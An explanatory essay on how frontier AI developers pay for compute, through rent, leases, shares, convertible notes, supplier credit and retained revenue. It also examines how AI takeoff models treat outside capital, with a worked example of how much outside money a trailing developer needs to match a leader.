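# Outside capital and retained earnings as ways to pay for frontier AI compute

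## How a frontier developer pays for compute

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models among the most capable of their time. The best known in late 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Their main expense is compute, which means the AI chips they can use, the data centres that house the chips and the power that runs them. A developer needs compute to train new models and to run finished models for customers, which engineers call inference. Compute is usually measured in gigawatts of electrical power or in H100-equivalents. A gigawatt is roughly the power drawn by a million American homes. H100-equivalents express any mix of chips as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak performance.

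The developer with the most revenue from its AI models at a given time is the leader, and the others are followers. The leader can put more of its own revenue into its next order of chips, and the better models that result may bring in still more revenue. Followers have to raise the difference from other sources. Some forecasts of very fast AI progress, in which a small early lead grows into a large one, depend on whether followers can raise enough to keep up in compute.

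### Building, renting and leasing

Computing hardware accounts for most of the cost of an AI data centre. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), estimated a typical cost of $44 billion for each gigawatt that reaches the servers, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for land, construction, cooling and the rest. The total cost is nearer $30 billion per gigawatt of power for the whole site, since cooling and other overheads use part of the supply. People who quote a price per gigawatt do not always say which measure they mean. The chairman of the server maker Foxconn gave a price of up to $47 billion per gigawatt for sites built around Vera Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 chip system, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Some $32 billion of that is for about 3,500 racks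 of servers at $9.1 million each.

Chips wear out or fall behind within a few years, so a yearly cost is easier to compare with rent than the purchase price is. Epoch AI has modelled the yearly cost of a gigawatt of an earlier Nvidia system owned by a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud and data-centre companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Meta. In the model, each dollar of servers costs 24 cents a year and each dollar of buildings costs 13 cents, enough to recover the price and pay a return to those who financed it. The total is about $8.5 billion a year. It would be $13 billion if the hardware lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven. Electricity, at the prices and usage that Epoch AI assumes, comes to only about $0.6 billion. Most of the cost of compute is therefore the cost of equipment and the capital behind it, so a company that can raise money cheaply has a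 significant advantage.

Rent is higher, at roughly $10 billion to $15 billion a year for a gigawatt in 2026, according to Dylan Patel, founder of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* that the price had begun to climb. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given Dwarkesh Patel the same range earlier in the year. At $12 billion a year, four years of rent would pay for the data centre and everything in it.

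Google and Meta own most of their AI compute, while Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent theirs from cloud companies (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). An owner must raise the full price upfront and bears the risk that newer chips will make its own obsolete. A renter needs much less money upfront, but its cloud provider may also be a competitor. Anthropic has warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could prioritize their own compute needs over Anthropic's (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). It also disclosed that compute under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year deals (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026).

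Leasing a dedicated site falls between owning one and renting from a cloud provider. Partner companies find the land and power, then put up the building and run it, while the developer leases the chips inside for its sole use. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) explained that this arrangement lets a developer commit to the building early and to the chips later. The landlord raises the forty-odd billion dollars by borrowing from a bank against the rent promised in the developer's signed lease.

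### Where the money comes from

Internal funds are the cash left from a developer's own sales after it has paid its costs other than compute. Writers on AI takeoff, the prospect of AI progress becoming very rapid, often call this money retained earnings. Accountants use that term more narrowly, for past profits that a company has kept rather than paid out as dividends, and a developer can have plenty of internal funds without ever having made a profit. The money comes from customers, who get the use of the models but no claim on the company, and who can quickly stop paying. Kahn reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) that much of Anthropic's revenue comes under contracts that let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

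Outside capital is money from anyone but customers. Selling shares is the simplest way to raise it. The buyer gets part of the company, with a claim on future profits and usually a vote. The company never has to repay the money, and a disappointed shareholder can only sell to someone else or refuse to buy more next time. The company raises money only from newly issued shares. Anthropic filed for a public offering in October 2026. Under the terms it set out that November, it was offering about 801 million shares of its own and would receive nothing from the 24 million that existing holders were selling, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic also has a separate class of non-voting shares, which mostly belongs to its business partners.

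A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares, usually on terms agreed in advance. The holder takes the shares if the company prospers, or can ask for repayment when the note falls due if the company only survives. Young companies like these notes because they bring in cash before anyone has to agree on what the company is worth. Once the holder has paid the full amount, it has no more promised money to withhold from the company.

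Ordinary loans and bonds pay the lender interest and return its money on fixed dates, but give it no share in the borrower's success. (A bond is a loan split into pieces that investors can trade.) The lender normally can't demand early repayment unless the borrower breaks the terms, but it can refuse to lend again when the debt falls due. Lenders look above all for a reliable payer. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, said in a sponsored article in The Information that markets will always finance building for customers with good credit. CoreWeave has an interest in lenders believing this.

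A young developer may not have strong enough credit to borrow the money itself, so another company can borrow it instead. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a new company, a "special purpose vehicle", borrows money, buys chips that use Broadcom's technology and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom backs the resale value of the chips, up to the amount of the debt that has first claim on them. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, the lenders holding that debt would have the chips and Broadcom's backing to fall back on.

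Broadcom's part in that deal is a form of supplier finance, which is investment or credit from a company that also sells the developer chips or cloud services. The supplier gets interest or shares as well as a sale. Sometimes the credit replaces payment, as with the notes Rijo described in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). Broadcom accepts these notes in place of quarterly chip rent, and Anthropic can never draw them in cash. The 9% annual interest is added to the debt every quarter, so a dollar of deferred rent would grow to about $1.56 in five years. Suppliers may also pay in instalments. Google's and Amazon's money for Anthropic depends partly on milestones, so a supplier can hold back the remainder if the developer falls short, and an announced investment can be much larger than the cash received so far. Anthropic told investors that the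 Broadcom loan creates potential conflicts of interest, as Dina reported in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (2026).

An AI unit inside a larger company can draw on parent funding, which is money from the parent's other businesses. The parent already owns whatever the unit produces, so it doesn't need interest or new shares in return, and it can cut the budget at any time. Outsiders see little of these transfers. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta together own around a third of the world's AI compute, but its estimate that their frontier AI labs use about half of that compute is only a first guess.

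### Reading a developer's accounts

A sources-and-uses table lists where a company's money came from in a period and where it went. The figures below cover one year at an invented developer that rents most of its compute, buys a little, and raises more money than it immediately needs.

| Sources | $ billion | Uses | $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments from customers | 40 | Compute rent | 40 |
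| New shares | 15 | Staff and other running costs | 12 |
| Convertible notes | 10 | Purchase of chips and buildings | 10 |
| Bank loan | 5 | Addition to cash in the bank | 12 |
| Supplier's credit in place of rent | 4 | | |
| **Total** | **74** | **Total** | **74** |

This developer spent $50 billion on compute, with $40 billion going to rent and $10 billion to purchases. It had $28 billion of internal funds, which was the $40 billion it received from customers minus $12 billion of other costs. Outside capital covered the remaining $22 billion. The developer raised $34 billion of outside capital in total and still had $12 billion of it in the bank at the end of the year. When one developer is trying to match another's compute, what counts is how much of its outside capital it spends, which may be well below the amount it announces in a funding round.

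Revenue, the value of the year's sales, was $40 billion. Published revenue figures are hard to compare for two reasons. Journalists often quote annualised revenue, a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year, which for a fast-growing company can be far above its revenue over the past twelve months. Companies may also account differently for sales through cloud partners. Anthropic counts these sales at full price and treats the partner's fee as an expense, according to the research firm PitchBook's account of its prospectus in EconoTimes' *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss* (2026). A developer that counted only its own share would report less revenue from the same customers.

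Operating profit is revenue less the costs of running the business, whether or not the company has paid those costs in cash. The costs here are $40 billion of rent, $12 billion for staff and other items, and $2 billion of depreciation, because accountants spread the $10 billion purchase over, say, five years. The result is an operating loss of $14 billion. Operating cash flow counts only the cash that the ordinary business brings in or uses. The supplier deferred $4 billion of the rent and the depreciation involved no payment, so the outflow was $8 billion. Operating cash flow also excludes purchases of chips and buildings, which are reported as capital expenditure. A developer that owns its chips will therefore tend to report a better operating cash flow than one that rents the same amount of compute.

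Net profit or loss comes last, after interest, tax and changes in the value of what the company owns and owes. A change in the value of convertible notes can outweigh everything else in this figure. Suppose the invented developer was worth $100 billion when it sold its $10 billion of notes, and the notes convert into a tenth of the company. By December investors value it at $300 billion, so the shares due to the noteholders are worth $30 billion. If the developer carries its notes at market value, it has to raise the recorded debt from $10 billion to $30 billion and record the $20 billion increase as a loss. Leaving interest and tax aside, it then reports a net loss of $34 billion for a year in which its bank balance grew by $12 billion.

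The company spends no cash when its convertible notes rise in value. It also spends none when the holders convert, because it issues new shares to them and the debt disappears. The other shareholders then own a smaller part of a more valuable company. The reported loss is largest when investors are most enthusiastic. According to PitchBook figures in EconoTimes, Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion came from convertible notes, alongside an operating loss of $693 million and a positive operating cash flow of $3.9 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers those notes effectively converted already. OpenAI's accounts for 2025 have a similar gap of about $40 billion between operating loss and net loss, which capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, attributes to the same kind of revaluation.

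### Compute commitments

A compute commitment is a contract to buy or lease compute in future years. Suppose that in December the invented developer agrees to rent two more gigawatts for five years, starting the following summer, at $12 billion per gigawatt a year. It has committed $120 billion, but the figures in the table stay the same. The contract is not a source of money, and it is not yet a use of money because the developer hasn't paid anything. The developer will have to pay the rent each year with money from customers or new outside capital.

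Many of these contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning the buyer owes the money whether or not it uses the compute. Forlini put the commitments in Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus at $542 billion to $567 billion, and Kahn put them at as much as $750 billion. Global Data Center Hub traced such differences to the filing's several measures, which cover different layers of spending and overlap, so adding them up would count some spending twice.

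Developers sign contracts for compute a year or two before it is ready, when they can only guess at demand. Amodei gave Patel the hypothetical example of a developer whose revenue had been growing tenfold a year. It might expect revenue of $1 trillion by the end of 2027 and order compute to match. If revenue then came to $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the developer from bankruptcy.

He also argued that profits and losses in this business come largely from errors in such forecasts. In his example, a developer pays $100 billion a year for compute and expects to use half for customers, who would bring in $150 billion, and half for training. Ignoring other costs, it would make $50 billion. If customers need only $30 billion worth of compute, revenue falls proportionally to $90 billion and the developer loses $10 billion. It then has $70 billion worth of compute for training instead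 of $50 billion, if it has the cash or credit to cover the loss.

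## What takeoff models assume about who pays

The self-financing assumption is that a developer's spending on compute rises and falls with its own revenue, so a developer with twice its rival's revenue buys twice as much compute. Anyone who expects a small lead in revenue to grow into a large lead in compute is relying on this assumption. To show the gap widening, a model must include both this assumption and at least two developers. Most published models of AI takeoff include neither, and several describe the whole economy without representing individual developers.

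### Models of the whole economy

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built an early formal model of takeoff. Its median estimate was that the world would take about three years to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Progress in the model depends on the "effective compute" of the largest training run. Effective compute is software quality multiplied by computing power per dollar and by dollars spent.

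Davidson assumed that the world would "wake up" to the value of AI once it could readily automate 6% of tasks. World spending on AI computing would then double every three years, and the largest training run would use a rapidly growing fraction of the world's chips until that fraction reached a limit. Spending on that one run could rise to about 1% of world output, or roughly $1 trillion when he wrote. He based his guess about world spending on past chip sales, the time it takes to build a chip factory and the growth of munitions production in wartime, rather than on anyone's budget.

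In this model, AI helps to pay for compute only by raising world output. If automation raises the growth of world output from 3% to 7% a year, spending on training also grows four percentage points faster. In a footnote, Davidson wrote that the early growth in investment could come from AI companies reinvesting their revenue or from impressive demonstrations that attract outside investors. He modelled neither in detail. He also listed the omission of investors' incentives among the model's limitations and called his assumptions about investment "hacky".

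Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) replaces these assumed growth rates with the choices of an imaginary planner, who divides the whole economy's output between consumption and investment in chips, research and other equipment. The planner maximizes the value of consumption over time, giving later consumption less weight. Households therefore pay for compute by consuming less than they could. The model also includes adjustment costs, which make a rapid build-up of chips more expensive than a gradual one.

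The planner in the basic version of GATE foresees the future perfectly, so it can pay for chips well before AI produces enough to cover their cost. An optional setting instead gives the planner beliefs about how much compute automation will require, and it revises them as results come in. Either way, the planner behaves more like a venture investor than a company spending last year's revenue. Epoch AI used a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about the structure of the AI market, and left other market structures to later work.

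Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, gave the flow of money a more explicit role. Their model consists of research sectors, and progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. Alongside this technological feedback loop runs an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, if the two loops together outweigh the tendency of new ideas to become harder to find. The economists ran a simulation based on recent trends in AI. Full automation of software research, with only 5% automation in other sectors, led to a singularity within six years. (A singularity is a point at which the equations give infinite output.)

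All three models leave out outside capital because it doesn't change the total that the economy can spend on chips. When an investor buys shares in a developer, money moves from one part of the economy to another. The models are therefore equally consistent with one developer that pays for everything out of its sales and with ten developers funded by venture capital. They also leave out companies that trail the leader, so to model a widening gap between companies, a reader has to add the second company and decide who funds it.

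### The economic feedback loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the economic loop in a form that can apply to an economy or a company. Better AI raises output, and higher output pays for more compute and brings in more data, both of which improve the AI further. The paper examines self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers, stop growing.

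The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. For example, an elasticity of 0.5 between capability and output means 1% more capability brings 0.5% more output. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration uses eight elasticities. In the table, algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less training compute to reach a given capability.

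| Elasticity | Quantity that rises by 1% | Quantity that responds |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}$ | Algorithmic efficiency (*A*) | Speed of algorithmic improvement |
| $\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}$ | AI capability (*C*) | Speed of algorithmic improvement |
| $\varepsilon_{\dot A,E}$ | Compute for experiments (*E*) | Speed of algorithmic improvement |
| $\varepsilon_{\dot A,K}$ | Compute for running AI on research (*K*) | Speed of algorithmic improvement |
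| $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ | Algorithmic efficiency (*A*) | AI capability |
| $\varepsilon_{C,T}$ | Training compute (*T*) | AI capability |
| $\varepsilon_{C,D}$ | Data (*D*) | AI capability |
| $\varepsilon_{Y,C}$ | AI capability (*C*) | Output (*Y*) |

Acceleration sustains itself when three terms add up to more than 1:

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}}\;+\;\varepsilon_{Y,C}\,(\varepsilon_{C,T}+\varepsilon_{C,D})\;+\;\frac{\varepsilon_{C,A}\,\varepsilon_{Y,C}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}}\,(\varepsilon_{\dot A,E}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,K})\;>\;1$$

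The first term is the core loop, in which AI helps find better algorithms that make it more capable. This loop needs no extra money. The second term covers output that goes into training compute and data, which raise capability directly. It doesn't depend on better algorithms, so a developer could in principle accelerate just by selling more and training on more chips. The third term covers output that goes into research compute, which speeds up the search for better algorithms.

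Both fractions have the same denominator, which is larger the more each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The formula applies only if the elasticity in that denominator is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates well below 1 for industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

Some invented numbers show how the terms combine. This example leaves out data and assumes that past improvements neither help nor hinder new ones, so the denominator is 1. If a 1% rise in capability speeds up algorithmic improvement by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 0.8%, the core loop has a strength of 0.4. If output rises by 0.5% for each 1% rise in capability, and capability rises by 0.8% for each 1% rise in training compute, the second term is also 0.4. If the two elasticities for research compute add up to 0.6, the third term is 0.24. The total is 1.04,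 which is just enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though the core loop alone would fall far short.

The real values are very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calibrated only the core loop, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. By their calculation, the core loop would be strong enough if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated a gain of about 9% per point for the period since coding agents appeared, with signs of a recent increase. The calibration leaves out the five other elasticities that the two economic terms require.

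### Output as one company's revenue

Cunningham and colleagues wrote that output in their condition may mean an economy's GDP or a single AI company's revenue. In the second case, a company's AI models improve, its revenue grows and it can afford more chips. They consider it self-evident that this is already happening. If output means company revenue, their takeoff model does assume self-financing.

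The assumption is in the link from output to compute. Cunningham and colleagues set the elasticity of this link to 1, so it has no symbol in the formula. If output rises by 1%, the compute that the company adds each year also rises by 1%. They call this "Solow-like", after the economist Robert Solow, in whose growth model an economy invests a fixed fraction of its output every year.

One-for-one here means that spending on new compute grows by the same percentage as revenue. A developer that spends 50 cents on new compute for every dollar of revenue meets the assumption if that ratio stays the same as revenue grows. So does one that spends $1.50 and gets the extra money from investors. The assumption therefore excludes only outside capital that moves independently of revenue, which is the kind a follower would need to catch up with a leader.

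Suppose a developer spends $20 billion of its revenue on new compute each year, and an investor adds another $20 billion however well the developer does. If revenue rises by 1%, the developer's contribution rises by $0.2 billion, but the total budget rises by only 0.5%. The elasticity of the compute budget with respect to revenue is therefore 0.5 instead of 1, which halves both economic terms in the condition and lowers the total in the earlier example from 1.04 to 0.72. The investor has doubled the developer's compute budget but weakened the loop between revenue and compute. The loop recovers as revenue grows and the fixed $20 billion becomes a smaller part of the budget. Investors could also strengthen the loop if a good year excited them enough that their contribution grew faster than revenue.

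The formula describes compute that accumulates, as it does when a company buys chips. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute, so this year's rent pays only for this year's compute. The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is the same as long as rent is a fixed share of revenue, but the loop runs faster because compute responds to revenue immediately.

A more serious difficulty is that, in the company version, a growing developer buys more chips without much effect on their price. This is reasonable for a small buyer, but a developer that uses a fifth of the world's AI compute would probably drive up its own costs. The model also includes only one company, so it shows how revenue can fund a developer's growth but not whether that developer would outgrow its rivals.

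### Developers that can raise money

In Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, the developer has a second source of money. Their equation for the change in its capital over time amounts to this:

**change in capital = reinvested profit + outside capital − cost of raising it − depreciation − operating and compliance costs**

Each year, the developer can raise outside capital only up to a fixed proportion of its existing capital. For example, with capital of $100 billion, a limit of 30% a year and a financing cost of 10%, it could raise $30 billion and keep $27 billion. The equation subtracts the cost immediately, like a banker's fee, with no later interest or repayment. It also doesn't distinguish between loans and shares, although the limit is one that a lender might impose.

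Jafari and colleagues proved from these rules that capital grows at most exponentially in the long run. Outside capital can add only a fixed percentage each year. Profit can't speed up growth indefinitely either, because each extra dollar of capital earns less than the one before and large orders push up the price of chips. Money alone therefore could not produce runaway progress, but a developer could still achieve it if its algorithms improved fast enough and its power and data connections kept up.

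This limit suits a mature company with assets to pledge. A new developer with a promising model but almost no assets could raise almost nothing under it, though venture capital mainly funds such companies. If the limit applied to real developers, outside capital would most help those that were already large. Jafari and colleagues left interactions between several AI systems to future work, so their framework has no trailing developer with which to test this.

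*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models several developers that compete on price and research spending. Each one maximises the present value of its future profits at a fixed interest rate. If a project costs $10 billion today and will bring in $12 billion next year, that future income is worth about $10.9 billion now at 10% interest, so the developer goes ahead regardless of its revenue this year.

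If a takeoff model assumes that finance is always available at the going rate, a revenue lead doesn't make a developer better able to pay for compute, because a follower with equally good prospects can spend just as much. In practice, lenders and investors can refuse, and they disagree about which prospects are good. The opposite assumption is that developers pay for compute entirely from their own earnings. Real developers fall somewhere between the two.

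### Leaders and followers

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Davidson mainly about countries, describes a lead that widens over time. In his simplest case, a country's growth rate is proportional to its own output, so bigger economies grow faster. If one economy is eight times the size of another and they start out growing at 8% and 1% a year, the larger one is 36 times the size of the other after ten years. The ratio would have stayed at eight if both had grown at the same constant rate.

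This is the self-financing assumption applied to countries. Davidson pointed out that it makes sense only if everything a country needs for growth comes from within. Countries that trade grow as a bloc, and in his example a bloc with 75% of world output outgrows a United States that has 25% and doesn't trade with it. Outside capital can have a similar effect for companies, because a follower with access to the world's savings can spend more than its own customers pay it.

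Another objection, which Davidson found fairly convincing, is that countries behind the leader can copy its technology more cheaply than the leader can invent it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) has a related result for AI research. When organisations share their improvements, the field as a whole can reach self-amplifying progress even if none of them could alone. Copying can give a follower better algorithms, but the follower still has to pay for the chips to run them.

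At the end of the essay, Davidson considered whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The first company to automate AI research might make a burst of rapid progress, then secure its lead by buying the vast majority of AI compute. He suggested it could do this because its better algorithms would get more out of each chip, or because its far better demonstrations would attract more investment. In the second case, outside capital widens the gap, and the leader doesn't need more revenue than its rivals. Davidson thought the whole scenario plausible but unlikely, since the company would also have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before rivals caught up.

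*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, gives the clearest forecast for named companies. Using OpenAI as an illustrative leader, it projects that the company's share of the world's AI compute will rise from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027, while the world total grows 2.25-fold each year. (Epoch AI estimates that the total tripled in 2025.) Dean projected each company's share directly, without deriving it from a budget.

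Outside capital plays a large part in this forecast. Microsoft and Amazon, as investors in OpenAI and Anthropic, build much of the compute that the developers rent. The leading company starts building its own data centres in late 2026 and spends about $90 billion to acquire 6% of the world's AI compute. Dean considered this consistent with annualised revenue of $50 billion at the end of 2026. He expected revenue to grow about threefold a year, which would bring the company's 2027 sales to roughly $90 billion. The new data centres alone would cost about that much, so the company would need other money to pay its staff and rent the rest of its compute.

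Revenue matters in the forecast mainly because it helps developers raise outside capital. Dean put Anthropic's share of compute in 2024 slightly below OpenAI's because Anthropic had less revenue and fewer users, and "therefore" less access to capital. This is a looser form of the self-financing assumption, in which investors can supply the money but provide more to developers that already have more revenue. A follower then earns less and can also raise less.

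By the same reasoning, Dean projects that Meta's share of the world's compute will fall from 12% to 9% by the end of 2027, because revenue from its mostly open models would not justify building as fast as its rivals. But he projects that xAI's share will rise from 2% to 9%, faster than the leader's. He expects xAI's hardware spending to reach about $100 billion, which he attributes to "decent AI revenue" and Elon Musk's backing.

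## How much outside money cancels a revenue lead

In Dean's forecast, xAI gains on the leader partly because Elon Musk can bring in money beyond xAI's revenue. The calculation below uses imaginary companies to illustrate how much outside money a follower in that position needs. It doesn't come from any of the takeoff models.

### The parity condition

A developer's compute budget for a year comes from its internal funds and from the outside capital that it spends on compute:

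$$B = aR + X$$

Here *B* is the budget, *R* is the year's revenue, *a* is the share of revenue left after every cost except compute, and *X* is the outside capital. For a developer with $100 billion in revenue and $40 billion in non-compute costs, *a* is 0.6.

If a leader (*L*) and a follower (*F*) pay the same price for compute, they get equal amounts when their budgets are equal. Solving for the follower's outside capital gives the parity condition:

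$$X_F = a(R_L - R_F) + X_L$$

The follower must make up for the leader's larger internal funds and match whatever the leader raises. If *a* is 0.6, the follower needs 60 cents of outside capital to cancel each dollar of the revenue lead, because the leader spends the other 40 cents on things like staff. A follower with two-thirds of the leader's revenue could match the leader's internal funds without investors by spending 90 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, but it would have to cut its other costs by three-quarters.

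Some followers only want to avoid falling further behind. A follower with a fraction *k* of the leader's compute keeps that fraction if

$$X_F = a(kR_L - R_F) + kX_L$$

Suppose a leader has revenue of $150 billion and raises no outside money, while a follower has half as much compute and revenue of $50 billion. With an *a* of 0.6, the follower needs $15 billion of outside money to keep half the leader's compute and $60 billion to draw level. A small developer can keep its place without outside money if it earns as much per gigawatt as the leader, which for this follower would mean revenue of $75 billion.

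### A worked example

Suppose both developers start with 5 gigawatts of compute, which rents for $12.5 billion per gigawatt a year, and both have an *a* of 0.6. The leader has better models and earns $30 billion per gigawatt, while the follower earns $20 billion. Each year's budget pays for the next year's compute, and the leader raises no outside capital.

In year one, the leader has revenue of $150 billion and keeps $90 billion for compute, enough to rent 7.2 gigawatts. The follower has revenue of $100 billion and keeps $60 billion, enough for 4.8 gigawatts, so it needs another $30 billion to match the leader. The table shows what happens if the follower raises the money from outside every year, with dollar amounts in billions.

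| Year | Compute of each (GW) | Leader's revenue | Follower's revenue | Budget of each | Follower's outside capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 150 | 100 | 90.0 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 216 | 144 | 129.6 | 43.2 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 311 | 207 | 186.6 | 62.2 |

The outside money the follower needs grows by 44% a year, because it earns $10 billion less than the leader on every gigawatt and the number of gigawatts keeps growing. It needs 30% of its revenue in outside money each year, for a total of $135 billion over three years. Without any outside money, the follower would have 4.4 gigawatts in year four, compared with the leader's 14.9.

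If the leader also raises $20 billion a year, the follower needs $50 billion in year one, $72.8 billion in year two and $105.6 billion in year three. Over the three years, the leader raises $60 billion, but the follower has to raise $93 billion more than in the previous case, because each dollar the leader raises buys compute that earns more for the leader than the same compute earns for the follower.

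Rent doesn't appear in the parity condition, but it affects how fast the required outside money grows. At a rent of $18 billion per gigawatt, the leader's $90 billion would only renew its 5 gigawatts, and the follower would need the same $30 billion every year.

The condition changes if the leader and the follower pay different prices. A follower that paid $15 billion per gigawatt while the leader paid $12.5 billion would need $48 billion of outside money in year one. A follower that owned its compute at a yearly cost of $8.5 billion per gigawatt, the figure Epoch AI modelled for a hyperscaler, could match the leader's 7.2 gigawatts for about $61 billion, nearly all of it from its own revenue. But someone would first have to pay the $40-odd billion that each gigawatt costs to build.

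### When the supply of compute is fixed

The analysis so far assumes that both developers can rent as much compute as they can pay for. In practice, chip factories and data centres take years to build, so the supply in any one year is close to fixed. If the two developers bid for all of it, each developer's share of the compute equals its share of their combined budget. The price per gigawatt is the combined budget divided by the supply.

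Suppose 12 gigawatts are available for the coming year:

| Leader's budget ($bn) | Follower's budget ($bn) | Price per GW ($bn) | Leader's compute (GW) | Follower's compute (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60 | 12.5 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| 90 | 90 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 120 | 90 | 17.5 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| 120 | 120 | 20.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The follower still needs $30 billion to match the leader, but it now gains compute by taking it from the leader. If the leader then adds $30 billion and the follower adds another $30 billion to match, each still has 6 gigawatts. The extra $60 billion goes to data centre owners and their suppliers.

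Real developers also compete with other buyers, who use most of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's estimate. Developers can win some of this compute by bidding more. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, Dylan Patel argued, almost anyone can rent a server rack, download a free model such as China's Kimi and sell its output at a profit. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI would have to pay $25 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt to get 70% of the world's compute in 2028. Microsoft could also bid high. According to SemiAnalysis, it has full access to OpenAI's models and can earn as much per megawatt as OpenAI does, without paying to train them.

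### Rent and revenue per gigawatt in 2026

The example's rent of $12.5 billion is the middle of Patel's range for 2026. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025) gives a slightly lower figure of $10 billion per gigawatt, based on a contract for Google's AI chips that it estimates at about $12 billion a year for 1.2 gigawatts.

Some compute costs far more, such as the compute SpaceX has rented to Anthropic and Google for, by Patel's account, $25 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt. SpaceX could charge that much because it built the compute before looking for a customer. Most builders can't borrow until a customer signs, which weakens their bargaining position. Patel therefore expects most compute to rent for less than $20 billion per gigawatt even at the end of 2027.

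Revenue per gigawatt is harder to estimate. Patel put it at $30 billion to $40 billion in August 2026 and said Anthropic's had gone as high as $50 billion. He seems to mean revenue per gigawatt of inference compute, since he compares it with the cost of serving customers. He estimates that developers use only about 40% of their compute to serve customers and the rest for research and training.

A rough check supports this reading. Epoch AI (2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August. Patel estimates that they had just under 4 gigawatts of compute in total at the start of the year and would have more than 10 at the end, so they probably had 7 or 8 in August. That gives $13 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt of total compute, and $33 billion to $38 billion per gigawatt that served customers.

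The example applies its revenue figures of $30 billion and $20 billion per gigawatt to all of a developer's compute, so both are high for August 2026. At $15 billion and $10 billion, the leader would have $45 billion of internal funds but would need $62.5 billion just to keep its 5 gigawatts. It would have to raise the other $17.5 billion from outside, and the follower would have to raise $32.5 billion. A leader could do without outside capital only at a later stage, when revenue passes about $21 billion per gigawatt. Anthropic's small operating loss in the first half of 2026 suggests that it was already close to paying for its compute from sales.

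Patel expects revenue to reach $70 billion to $80 billion per gigawatt of total compute by the end of 2027, if developers can keep releasing their best models. Matching the leader would then cost much more. If the leader earned $75 billion per gigawatt and the follower $50 billion, the follower would need $75 billion in the first year to match a leader with 5 gigawatts.

Sales through cloud partners distort comparisons of revenue per gigawatt. Anthropic counts these sales at full price and pays for the compute behind them. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20% of the revenue and didn't pay for the compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A gigawatt that brought in $30 billion through a cloud partner would have added $30 billion and one gigawatt to Anthropic's figures, but $6 billion and no gigawatts to OpenAI's.

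Companies with equal compute can also use different amounts of it for training. In the example, the leader would use about 4.3 of its 7.2 gigawatts for research and training if it followed Patel's split. The follower could match that from its own 4.8 gigawatts, but it would have only half a gigawatt left for customers and hardly any revenue the next year. Outside capital lets a follower train at the leader's scale and keep its customers.

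### What investors are paying for

In *The Cost of Capital, Corporation Finance and the Theory of Investment*, Modigliani and Miller (1958) made the classic argument that the source of a company's money makes no difference. They assumed perfect capital markets, no taxes, and investors who agree about what companies can expect to earn. They proved that under these assumptions a company should judge an investment by the return investors demand from companies of similar risk, whether it pays with loans, new shares or retained earnings.

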